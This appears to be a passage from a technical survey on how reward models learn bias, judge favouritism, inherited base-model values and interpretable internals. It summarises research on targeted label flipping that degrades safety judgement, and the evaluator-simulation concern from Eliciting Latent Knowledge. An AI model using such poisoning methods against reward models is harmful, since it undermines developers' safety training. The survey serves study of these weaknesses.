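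In a second experiment, the researchers changed the labels. The task was to recommend one of two occupations, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, to a person whose name and pronouns indicated a gender. They flipped a growing share of the labels to favour the stereotyped choice and trained ordinary neural reward models on them. As the share grew, policies trained with those reward models gave more stereotyped job recommendations. Their film recommendations also became more stereotyped, so the reward models passed on the bias in the labels even beyond the task that introduced it. The reward built from behaviour scores passed on little of the bias, because it could record that a response treated men and women differently but not which of them benefited.

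AI judges may also favour text from related models. For *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the smaller ones against one another. For each pair of judges, the researchers calculated how far a small model's win rate under the judge whose answers it was trained on exceeded its average win rate under both judges, as a percentage of that average. A small model that won 60 percent of the time under the first judge and 40 percent under the second would score 20 percent. They then averaged the scores for the two judges in each pair.

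| Pair of judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both judges in a pair evaluate the same responses, so a real difference in quality could produce these figures only if one judge were better at detecting it. The effect depends on the pair, since it is near zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Those two judges may have similar preferences, in which case each would favour the other's students as much as its own.

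Two papers disagree about whether judges favour their own model families. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which concerns medical questions, judges ranked two answers from their own family an average of 1.27 places higher, out of eight, than judges from other families did. Some of these judges were ranking their own answers, so part of the effect may be self-preference rather than family preference. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted both the human ratings of each answer and the opinion shared by judges from other families. The remaining family preferences were no larger than 0.035 standard deviations, and none was significant. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that simple comparisons can confuse such favouritism with real differences in quality. A reward model trained on a judge's labels would learn any such favouritism as part of its target.

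### Inferring the annotator from a few choices

An ordinary reward model has no input representing the annotator. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) compares this to assuming a single user with the average preference. Personalized reward models add such an input.

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), one network converts comparisons a person has already labelled into a list of numbers, z. The reward model then scores response y to prompt x as r(x, y, z), so the same response can score differently for different people. *LoRe* (2025) is simpler: everybody shares a few basic reward functions, and each person has their own weights on them. For a new person, the developer only has to learn the weights.

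A network given this input may not use it. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes models that learned to ignore z, because real choices are noisy and the text of the prompt and response was enough to fit most of them. One way to detect this is to reverse all of a person's choices and check how much the summary changes. A working summary should change a lot, since the reversed choices describe someone with opposite tastes.

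Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked for individual preferences in two datasets that record who made each choice. They took the hidden state h from a Skywork reward model and gave each person u a score of the form

> r_u = h · V(w + d_u)

V holds the shared reward functions, w holds the weights common to everyone, and d_u is the difference between one person's weights and w. Setting every d_u to zero leaves a single reward for the whole population, so the drop in accuracy measures how much the personal terms contribute.

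On Community Alignment, a dataset with a median of 225 comparisons per person in the sample, removing the personal terms changed held-out accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. With five comparisons from a new person, the personalized score was 1.2 points less accurate than the common one, and the difference shrank toward zero with more comparisons. On PRISM, the reward fitted to a person predicted that person's choices no better than the reward fitted to a randomly chosen stranger.

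The method can find individual preferences when they are strong. For 60 artificial users with planted tastes, each user's own reward was right 91 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for a single shared reward. When the researchers planted opposite preferences in two groups within the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent. Even among artificial users, though, the method matched only about half to the right planted taste.

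The real annotators may still have had individual preferences. They may have been too weak to detect, or the hidden state of a model trained on pooled choices may have kept little of what distinguishes people. For this reward model and these data, the experiment does rule out a large individual effect that a simple weighting of the hidden state could recover.

Earlier evidence for personalization was partly due to a formatting error. Eldagla and colleagues found that the public code for LoRe stored preferred responses as plain text but rejected ones as programming lists, with brackets and quotation marks. Removing this clue reduced accuracy from about 98 percent to about 59 percent, no better than the unpersonalized reward model.

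### Modelling the response or simulating its evaluator

A reward model could also represent a judge without distinguishing one annotator from another. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this possibility in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The developers train it to answer questions about the vault, and they check its answers against what they see on camera. The system might learn to report what it knows about the diamond, or it might learn to predict what a person watching the camera would believe. The two strategies give the same answers when the camera shows the vault accurately, but different answers if a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens.

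A reward model can score an answer for the derivative of x² sin x by working out whether it is right or by predicting whether an annotator would think it right. The two strategies give the same scores when annotators judge correctly, but predicting the annotators' judgement fits the labels better when they share a misconception. Suppose all annotators make the same mistake on 5 percent of pairs, and each strategy scores the response it favours 2 points higher than the other response. Predicting the annotators' judgement gives an average loss of 0.13. Judging correctness gives a loss of 2.13 on the mistaken pairs, which raises its average to 0.23. Careless errors create no such advantage, because neither strategy can predict them.

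Training pushes a reward model toward simulating annotators' beliefs to the extent that their errors are systematic and the model can predict them. The push may be weak if such errors are rare, and simulating a person's beliefs may take more computation than checking the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered penalizing computation for this reason, but also described cases in which the penalty would fail.

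A reward model can reproduce annotators' mistakes without simulating the annotators. If annotators overrate long answers, a model that adds points for length will make the same mistakes without representing anyone's beliefs. A model that simulates the evaluator should respond to information about what the evaluator knows. For example, a sign error should lower the score more if the model is told that the evaluator is a mathematician, and less if it is told that the evaluator has only ten seconds to judge the answer.

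The weak effects of Elle's steering prompts are slight evidence against the reward model representing an evaluator that the prompt can adjust. They provide little evidence about a fixed evaluator, because ordinary preference data never describe the annotator, so nothing in training teaches the network how such a description should change the score. A fairer test would attach a true description of the annotator to each training comparison, hold out some kinds of annotator, and check whether the score predicts the mistakes those annotators make.

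## What the reward model inherits from its base model

A reward model's preference that seems to come from the annotators may have been in the base model before training on comparisons began. Elle's survey results did not rule this out. A researcher can test it by training reward models from different base models on the same comparisons. Since the annotators' judgments are the same, any difference between the reward models that recurs across random seeds must come from the base models.

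The scalar head starts with random weights, so a base model has no ready-made score to pass on. It passes on its hidden states, which determine how training on one response affects the scores of others. If plain gradient descent trained the head alone, the final weights would be

> w = w₀ + Σ cᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here w₀ is the random start, hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses in comparison i, and every cᵢ is positive. Suppose the comparisons never mention freedom or love, and w₀ is too small to matter. The answer "Freedom" will still score higher than "Love" if its hidden state differs from that of "Love" in roughly the same direction as the hidden states of preferred responses differed from those of rejected ones.

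Suppose two base models have hidden states of two numbers each, and the sum is (2, 0) in both. If "Freedom" minus "Love" is (0.5, 0.3) in one model and (−0.5, 0.3) in the other, the score gaps are the dot products with (2, 0), which are 1 and −1. The same comparisons therefore produce opposite preferences between "Freedom" and "Love", a pair no annotator judged. Real training also changes the hidden states, so enough relevant comparisons could override the preference inherited from the base model.

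### Scoring every one-word answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced exhaustive token search, a way to look for such preferences without choosing test responses in advance. The method takes a prompt that calls for a one-word answer and scores every token in the reward model's vocabulary as the whole response. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2, including word fragments, code and emoji. All the responses share one prompt, so the arbitrary zero point does not affect their order.

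The researchers applied the search to ten open reward models, six Llama-based and four Gemma-based, with the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained a model of each kind on the same preference data. Of these two, the Gemma-based model gave its highest score to "LOVE" and the Llama-based model to "freedom". The Llama-based model favored "freedom" only slightly, scoring it 3.36 and "LOVE" 3.25. With that gap, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 53 percent of annotators would choose "freedom". This pair is not typical, since four of the six Llama-based models gave their highest score to a form of "love".

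The same two models also differed in what they scored lowest, which was mostly slurs and words for violence for the Gemma-based model and mostly fragments of code for the Llama-based one. The 2025 paper suggests that training for harmlessness left stronger traces in the Gemma-based model, and training for helpfulness in the Llama-based one. Both models were trained on the same preference data, so the difference more likely comes from their base models, although the two also differ in size.

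*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the base model accounts for about 27 percent of the variance in token-rank differences across all ten models. That figure seems to be for the base model considered alone. When the 2025 paper put base model, developer, size and RewardBench leaderboard position into one regression, leaderboard position accounted for nearly all the explained variance. A reduced regression with only two factors gave coefficients of 0.69 for leaderboard position and 0.05 for base model.

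Ten models are too few to separate these factors, and those with similar ranks usually shared a base model. Three of the four Gemma-based models ranked second, third and fifth, while the Llama-based models all ranked between tenth and twentieth.

The researchers also found a preference for common words. For the "greatest thing" prompt, more common words tended to score higher in eight of the ten models, and in five after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. They suggest that this preference comes from pretraining, which teaches a model how often words occur. But annotators may also prefer plain words, and this comparison cannot rule that out.

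### Agency and communion

The 2025 paper used three prompts, asking for the greatest, the best and the worst thing ever. The 2026 paper expanded these to 54, of which 27 asked for the best thing in various wordings and 27 for the worst. It used ten leading reward models and two word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. The first list covers agency, meaning individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, meaning relationships ("love", "friends"). The second covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. For each model and prompt, Christian and colleagues took the median rank of the words in each category.

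When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The differences had a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.40 to 0.43. If the results in each group are normally distributed, a random result from the higher group exceeds a random result from the lower group about 61 percent of the time.

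Llama-based models lean toward agency only in comparison with Gemma-based models, and both have more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.67 and 2.33.

The reversal between prompts is important because a model that gave some words higher scores whatever the question would not show it. The second word list shows the reversal less consistently. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models favoured authority and fairness words, and Gemma-based ones favoured care, loyalty and sanctity words. When it asked for the worst thing, the difference reversed only for care. It kept the same direction for authority, loyalty and sanctity, which looks more like a response to the words themselves than to what they name.

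### Tracing the preference to the language models

If reward models inherit this difference, the language models they are built on should show it too. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns as answers to the same prompts. Both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions showed the same pattern as the reward models, including the reversal.

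Pretrained models' answers can be misleading. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that three such models chose the first option on at least 94.9 percent of multiple-choice questions, and it does not treat those answers as evidence of the models' values. The one-word prompts list no options, so they avoid this bias toward the first option. A fixed bias also would not reverse when "best" in the prompt is changed to "worst".

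Christian and colleagues looked for the largest differences between two language models without using a word list. They adapted the implicit reward from direct preference optimization, which is the log ratio of the probabilities that a trained model and its reference policy assign to an answer. They applied it to models from different companies, treating Llama as if it were a fine-tuned version of Gemma, and examined which answers that fine-tuning would have rewarded.

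The plain log ratio gives too much importance to tokens that neither model would ever produce. Suppose Gemma gives a stray symbol a probability of 10⁻¹² and Llama gives it 10⁻⁹. The log ratio is 6.9, although nobody will see either model write the symbol. A word with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 has a log ratio of only 1.1. The mixture-weighted log ratio therefore multiplies by the average of the two probabilities, p for the first model and q for the second:

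> MWLR = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

The common word now scores 0.44 and the stray symbol a few billionths. As a check, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma to answer with one of ten authority-related words, such as "obedience" and "duty". On prompts not used in the fine-tuning, the measure ranked all ten words at the top.

For the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" was the token that most distinguished Llama 3.2 3B from Gemma 2 2B, with a score of 0.50. "Love" had the second-lowest score, −0.39, above only a formatting mark. When every Gemma 2 model was compared with every Llama 3 model of up to 70 billion parameters, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs, and the gap generally grew with the size of either model. The 21 results are not independent, because they come from three Gemma and seven Llama models answering one prompt, but they show that the difference is not limited to the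 smallest models.

Models with the same base can still have different preferences. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compared Llama 3.1 70B with Hermes 3.1, which has the same base weights but different post-training. Their preferences over 15 outcomes correlated at 0.05, while Llama's correlated at 0.57 to 0.60 with those of three unrelated models. However, Hermes gave a usable answer only 37.1 percent of the time, and its noisy results correlated weakly with those of every model in the study.

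### How much preference data removes it

The ten public reward models differ in their training data and methods, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B Instruct and used the same settings and data for both. The data came from a Skywork collection of about 77,000 comparisons and from samples of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons drawn from a second collection, Unified Feedback.

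With the Skywork data, the two reward models' rankings differed most at the start of training, and then each model moved toward the other. The Gemma-based model raised "choice" and lowered "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based one raised "families" and "compromises" and lowered "decision". Training on the comparisons was evidently moving both models toward similar rankings. But the ranks settled about a third of the way through training, before the gap had closed, and a second pass over the same comparisons did not close it.

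The amount of data mattered more than its source. About 100,000 comparisons or more seemed necessary to offset the difference between Llama and Gemma. Results for Qwen2.5 3B suggest that this threshold does not apply to every base model. The reward model built on it favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with the Llama-based model did not narrow during training on the Skywork data and remained after 106,000 Unified Feedback comparisons.

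In the second result, two public models still differed strikingly even though another developer had trained them on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its preferences. Three of the ten public reward models use this method, including both models in the "LOVE" and "freedom" example, so ordinary reward models may inherit less than the public sample suggests.

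Christian and colleagues' use of low-rank adaptation, which leaves the base model's weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, may have a similar effect. Training all the weights might remove the same gap with fewer comparisons. Regardless of how many are needed, more training runs from the same base model would not reveal the inherited preference, which is a concern for ensembles whose members share a base.

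### Inherited skills in full responses

Reward models also inherit abilities from their base models. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several base models on the same mixture of about 350,000 comparisons. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best reward model from each base. Tülu 3 is the Allen Institute's series of post-trained models, built on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B.

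| Base model | Average | Factuality | Math | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 64.9 | 72.0 | 61.2 | 82.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 68.2 | 73.3 | 57.9 | 89.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 68.7 | 76.4 | 61.7 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 74.3 | 61.7 | 89.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pretrained only | 68.2 | 69.9 | 68.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 74.7 | 71.6 | 79.8 |

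The models in the first four rows share their pretraining, so the differences among them come from what developers did afterwards. A reward model therefore inherits the effects of post-training too, and it can pick up the preferences of annotators whom another developer hired for an earlier round of training.

Malik and colleagues attribute the high mathematics scores of the Qwen-based models to Qwen's own strength in mathematics. The Instruct version led its Llama counterpart by about 10 points when trained on the combined data, but by 5 with only the Skywork comparisons and by less than 1 with only the Tülu comparisons. The mathematics subset has only 183 prompts, so some of this variation is noise. Still, a base model's advantage seems to depend on whether the training comparisons draw on it.

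### A preference for the model's own family

A Llama-based reward model might rank Llama's answers highly because they are good. To account for this, Malik and colleagues compared how reward models with different bases ranked the same answers. Each reward model ranked eight language models' answers to each of 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tülu each placed their own family's answers slightly higher than the other reward models did. As with the AI judges, some reward models may have been better at recognizing good answers.

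The preference persisted when the researchers compared only reward models trained on the same data. The training data also had an effect, as models trained on Tülu comparisons, which include responses written by Tülu, favoured Tülu's answers more.

A similar comparison of language models acting as judges found no clear preference of this kind. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 choices in which five models picked between a human-written description of a product, research paper or film and one written by a model. He separated the possible influences with the equation

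> share of choices = μ + a(writer) + b(judge) + γ (if writer and judge are the same model)

The term a measures how much a writer's text appeals to all judges, b measures how much a judge likes model-written text in general, and γ measures any remaining preference a judge has for its own text. His estimate of γ was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The study would probably have detected an effect of 3.4 points or more, but it could have missed a preference as slight as the one in RewardBench 2. The judges' shared preference for model-written text was much larger, with every judge choosing GPT-4's product descriptions over the human-written ones between 77 and 95 percent of the time.

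Żatuchin also reanalysed an experiment in which four models used passages to answer questions, and found an own-text effect of 14.8 points. He points out that a passage written by a model repeats what that model already treats as true, so a preference for its own text is hard to separate from agreement with the content.

The same could be true of reward models. If Llama learned the wrong date for a historical event in pretraining, a reward model built on Llama may fail to mark down a Llama answer that repeats the mistake, while one built on Qwen gives it a lower score. Familiar style is another possible cause, since Fein and colleagues report that reward models are biased toward the styles of particular language models. Splitting the answers into correct and incorrect ones would help separate the two causes, because shared mistakes should produce the preference for Llama answers mainly among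 incorrect answers, while familiar style should produce it in both groups.

### From single words to ordinary use

The evidence about values is less direct than the evidence about skills and model families because it comes almost entirely from one-word answers. Few people ask an assistant to name the greatest thing ever in one word, and few preference datasets contain such answers, so the base model may have unusual influence on their scores. The scores also depend heavily on details unrelated to values. In the 2025 experiments, one Gemma-based reward model gave "LOVE" a score of 4.56, but 9.05 when it was surrounded by asterisks, as in bold text.

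The 2026 paper cites longer answers from the earlier work as preliminary evidence that the findings generalize. Christian and colleagues produced those answers with an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. The results partly resembled the one-word findings, with "Love" and formatting marks appearing in high-scoring answers. But the researchers ran this search on only one reward model, based on Gemma, so the results can't show whether Llama-based and Gemma-based models also differ on longer answers.

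The range of models is also narrow. The main results compare two families, with Qwen as an exploratory third, and the reward models the researchers trained themselves had only two or three billion parameters.

A test with full responses could use requests on which agency and communion conflict. For example, a user might ask whether to accept a job far from home. One response would stress independence and career, and the other family and friends, with length, format and accuracy matched. The tester would score many such pairs with reward models trained on the same comparisons from different base models, and count how often each model scores the agency response higher. If the Llama-based models do so more often, the inherited difference extends to ordinary advice. Asking the original annotators to judge the same pairs would show which base model led to scores closer to their preferences.

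## Looking inside the network: what the score is computed from

A base model's preferences affect the score through the hidden states. Editing a response shows what changes the score. By measuring and changing the hidden states directly, researchers can also learn what the network calculated and whether the score depended on it.

### Splitting the score into contributions

An explicit reward model's score is w · h, the product of the head's weights and the last token's hidden state, plus a constant b. The hidden state is itself a sum. It starts as the embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token, and every layer adds the outputs of two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block transforms the information already at the token. Multiplying each term by w splits the score into contributions:

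> r = w · embedding + Σ (w · attention output + w · feed-forward output) + b

Llama and similar models also rescale the hidden state just before the head. For a given response, this multiplies every contribution to the score by the same factor, but that factor depends on all the blocks together.

In this example, the network has three layers and hidden states of two numbers, with w = (1, 0.5) and b = 0. Response A gives the correct derivative of x² sin x, and response B has the wrong sign.

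| Part | Adds for A | Adds for B | Contribution to A | Contribution to B | Score gap so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Layer 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Layer 3 | (2, −1) | (0, 0) | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |

A scores 4.4 and B scores 2.4. Layer 3 contributes 1.5 of the 2-point gap, and layer 1 contributes nothing.

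Now suppose the network detects the wrong sign in layer 1, and layer 3 adds (2, −1) only if layer 1 has added (1, 0). If a researcher replaces layer 1's output for A with its output for B, layer 3 adds nothing and A's score drops by 1.5. Layer 1 therefore matters as much as layer 3, although its contribution to the gap is zero.

A probe could also tell A from B using layer 1's output alone, and it would work just as well if layer 3 didn't use the difference. So a successful probe shows that the information is present, but only an intervention can show that the score depends on it.

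### Reading the score at each layer

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) applied this decomposition to two 32-layer reward models: an older 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and ArmoRM, which combines 19 separate scores. It used about 695 preference pairs per model, with 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity.

His layer readout multiplies w by the hidden state after each layer and records the first layer where the gap between the two responses reaches half its final size. In the example above, that is layer 3. In the Skywork model, it was on average 90 to 93 percent of the way through the network in all four categories.

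The network may identify the better response earlier than the readout suggests, because the readout detects only differences along w. In the example, the two responses already differ at layer 1, where the readout shows no gap. Fitting a separate probe at each layer would better show when the information first appears.

The contributions were also concentrated near the end of the network. The Skywork model's last feed-forward block was among the ten largest contributors in at least 198 of 200 pairs for helpfulness, safety and correctness. Any two categories shared at least nine of their ten main contributors. Nadaf interprets this late concentration as a sign of a single preference mechanism, but different judgements could begin in different earlier blocks and still reach the head through the same final ones.

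He also looked for directions in the hidden states that represent six concepts, including agreement and verbosity, and added each direction to the Skywork model's hidden state in varying amounts. The score rose linearly with the amount added for all six. But each slope was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine between that direction and w, which is roughly what multiplying by w would produce, so the intervention added little information beyond the cosines.

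The labels on these directions are doubtful too. Confidence and hedging should be opposites, but both directions raised the score. When Nadaf edited the responses instead, the same model gave lower scores to longer, more confident and more sycophantic versions. Nadaf tested only two or three pairs per feature, so this is weak evidence, but the conflict between the two results suggests that the directions contain something besides the concepts they are named after.

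### Swapping activations between responses

One example of activation patching is replacing layer 1's output for the preferred response, A, with its output for the rejected response, B. If A's score falls, the original output was necessary for that score. Putting layer 1's output for A into B tests whether that output is enough to raise B's score.

Nadaf patched all 64 blocks and compared the effects with the blocks' contributions. He did this for three pairs per model, one from each of three categories, rather than 695. The rank correlations were −0.45, −0.26 and −0.07 for the Skywork model and between −0.28 and 0.13 for ArmoRM. He concludes that a block's contribution doesn't predict its causal importance.

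For the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward block contributed the most to the score gap (5.60), but swapping late blocks had almost no effect. Nadaf attributes this to other paths through the network compensating for the missing output. That can't be true of the last block, because only the rescaling and the head come after it. Swapping its output at the final token should change the score by roughly its contribution to the gap.

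A more likely explanation is how the code handles length. The code copies outputs position by position and stops at the end of the shorter response. If the preferred response is longer, its final token, the only one the head uses, keeps its original output.

Swaps in early layers can garble the text, because they put the outputs for one response's words in the positions of another's. Swapping the first feed-forward block changed the score by 30.31, nearly five times the average gap of 6.4 in helpfulness pairs. With an effect that large, the swap seems more likely to have garbled the text than to have turned a good response into a worse one.

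The three-layer example shows that contributions and causal effects can differ, but this experiment is a poor measure of how much they differ in real reward models. A better experiment would need hundreds of pairs of equal-length responses that differ in a single token, such as a plus or minus sign in the derivative. Every position in one response would then have a counterpart in the other, and the swap would test only the sign.

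### Switching off formatting features

Individual entries in a hidden state rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, which approximates the state as a sum of a few features from a large set:

> h ≈ Σ zᵢ dᵢ + constant

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and zᵢ is how active it is. At the last layer, the feature contributes zᵢ (w · dᵢ) to the score. A feature at an earlier layer is processed by the rest of the network first, so measuring its effect on the score requires an intervention.

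Sun, Yu and colleagues (*SteerRM*, 2026) used such an intervention to study formatting. They had a language model write 500 responses in Markdown, a simple code for headings, bold text and lists, and then produce a second version of each with only the formatting marks removed. They looked for features consistently more active in the formatted version, set the ten strongest to zero, and rebuilt the hidden states from the rest.

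The researchers changed the internal state of six Llama-based reward models and tested them on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark designed to expose reliance on style. Accuracy on that part rose by 7.3 points on average, while overall performance held steady. This is good causal evidence for the surface interpretation, because the responses being scored stayed the same.

Sun and colleagues found most of the leading formatting features in layers 1 to 3, but they searched only layers 0 to 9. Their autoencoders came from the base model and did not reproduce the reward models' hidden states well beyond layer 9, so formatting may also affect later layers in ways this search could not detect. Even in the first ten layers, rebuilding the hidden states without removing any features typically changed scores by 0.65 to 1.14. The effect of removing features is therefore best measured against rebuilt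 states that still contain every feature.

The failure after layer 9 suggests that reward model training leaves the early layers much as they were in the base model and changes the later ones more.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies a similar method to edits that reverse a ranking without changing the substance of the responses. One such edit adds to the better answer a warning that it may be harmful or misleading. A small classifier detected the reversals much more accurately from sparse features than from raw hidden states. The features are calculated from the hidden states, so they contain no extra information, but they make the relevant information easier to find. The classifier may have learned only to recognize the added text. Suppressing the features substantially reduced the number of wrong rankings, which is better evidence that they contribute to the reversals.

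### Features for safety

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They fitted an autoencoder with 16,384 features to each model's hidden states and looked for features whose activity differed most between preferred and rejected responses. GPT-4o rated how relevant these features were to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the top rating.

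They then used the features to choose training pairs, flipped the labels on those pairs, and trained new reward models. The table gives accuracy for the smaller model after they flipped 5 percent of the labels.

| How the researchers chose the pairs | Safety (%) | Chat (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No labels flipped | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By the gap in score | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By the safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

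The features identified the pairs from which a reward model learns about safety, and changing those pairs left its judgement of ordinary chat intact. Flipping 0.5 percent of the labels, or about 500 pairs, lowered safety accuracy to 83.1 percent. But Shi and colleagues changed the training data and did not switch off the features in the network, so the experiment doesn't show that the original model's scores depended on them. A simple classifier that recognized refusals might have chosen many of the same pairs.

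The feature descriptions also need checking. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful material, but by the paper's own measure, this feature was more active in the preferred responses, which are generally the safer ones. The feature may respond to any discussion of harm, including a refusal.

### Building the score from features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoided the problem of later layers by removing them. Their model, SARM, keeps the first half of a Llama model, converts the hidden state at the last token into sparse features, and computes the score directly from those:

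> r = Σ wᵢ zᵢ

SARM uses an autoencoder that was trained on general web text and then frozen. The layers below it and the weights wᵢ were then trained on the Skywork comparisons. The largest version of SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a standard Skywork model built on Llama 8B. Replacing the trained autoencoder with random starting weights lowered SARM's score to 68.4. A reward model can therefore work well when its score is a sum of sparse features.

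The features with negative weights include one for insults and one for advice on theft and other harmful acts. One feature with a positive weight responds to technical text. GPT-4o described it as calculations and programming, with no reference to whether the calculations are right. Correct and incorrect solutions to a mathematics problem would probably both activate it. If so, its contribution would largely cancel when the two are compared. Another feature with a positive weight is labelled "ethical considerations", but it also responds to an offer to answer further questions.

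Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. Scores rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts and barely changed elsewhere. Changing wᵢ always changes the score when feature i is active, so the informative result is that this feature was active mainly on those preferred responses, as it should be. SARM's weights fully explain its own scores, but not how a standard reward model computes its scores.

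### ArmoRM's 19 labelled scores

ArmoRM attaches labels to its parts from the start. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, took an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, froze it, and fitted 19 linear heads to its last hidden state. Each head predicts one kind of rating from one of several datasets, such as the correctness of an answer, the readability of code, or whether a response is safe. A small gating network looks at the prompt and gives the heads weights gᵢ that add up to 1:

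> R = Σ gᵢ (rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity)

Because the underlying model was frozen, the heads are probes. If they predict ratings well, the ordinary reward model's hidden state contains information about those ratings, but its original score may not have depended on it. ArmoRM's score does, through the gating network.

Wang and colleagues subtracted the verbosity score, weighted by λᵢ, because most of the heads correlated strongly with verbosity. They set each λᵢ so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with predicted verbosity on one dataset. Suppose the helpfulness head gives two answers 0.7 and 0.6, the verbosity head gives them 0.8 and 0.4, and λ is 0.5. The corrected scores are 0.3 and 0.4, so the second answer now ranks higher. The correction may not remove the correlation on other data, and it can penalize an answer that is long because it is thorough.

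The labels also leave out who gave the ratings. ArmoRM has two helpfulness heads, one that predicts the ratings of 200 American annotators and one that predicts those of GPT-4. Wang and colleagues kept them separate because the two kinds of rater followed different instructions. Each head therefore predicts how a particular kind of rater scores helpfulness, which is the annotator interpretation.

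A fair test of a head's label uses pairs of responses whose ratings differ on one quality and match on the others. The head labeled with that quality should predict the difference better than the other heads do. If the safety head predicts differences in helpfulness just as well as the helpfulness head, the labels don't separate the two qualities. It would be a mistake to test a label by checking whether its head predicts people's overall preferences, because if annotators prefer the shorter response in 60 percent of pairs, a perfect verbosity head will agree with them only 40 percent of the time.

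Nadaf offers some evidence that ArmoRM's hidden states don't separate qualities cleanly. The directions he found for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity had pairwise cosine similarities between 0.34 and 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. Some of this overlap could come from how he grouped the pairs, since the preferred response in any category may be better in several ways.

His other ArmoRM results are harder to use because his readout was the plain average of the model's 19 heads, which ArmoRM never outputs. In this average, the gap between responses reached half its final size 64 to 78 percent of the way through the network, earlier than in the Skywork model and with more variation between pairs. He attributes this to ArmoRM's several heads. But the average ignores the gating network, so on a coding question it gives the code heads no more weight than the safety head. It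 also ignores the verbosity correction, so it adds verbosity, which the real score subtracts.

### Probes for a forecast and for the annotator

Studies of reward models' internals have tested the surface interpretation most directly, by removing formatting features and, in the earlier work on controlled edits, directions for length and hedging. On quality, they show that correctness ratings can be read from a reward model's hidden state, but not whether the score uses them. No one seems to have published probes of reward models for the expected final score or the annotator's identity.

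Researchers have looked for related information in other language models. In 2024, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues fitted probes to policies trained on feedback, to estimate what the policies had learned about that feedback (*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*). *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that predicts a language model's eventual reward while the model is still writing. The probe's training adjusts each prediction toward the next one, because a probe fitted directly to the final reward can succeed just by recognizing easy questions.

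A similar probe could test whether a standard reward model forecasts the score of the finished response. A specified policy would finish each prefix 32 times, and the target would be the average score of the finished responses. For the unfinished explanation in the earlier example, the target is 1.4, with a standard error of about 0.35. The tester would train a linear probe to predict the target from the hidden state at the end of each prefix, then check it on new prompts, comparing only prefixes that share a prompt.

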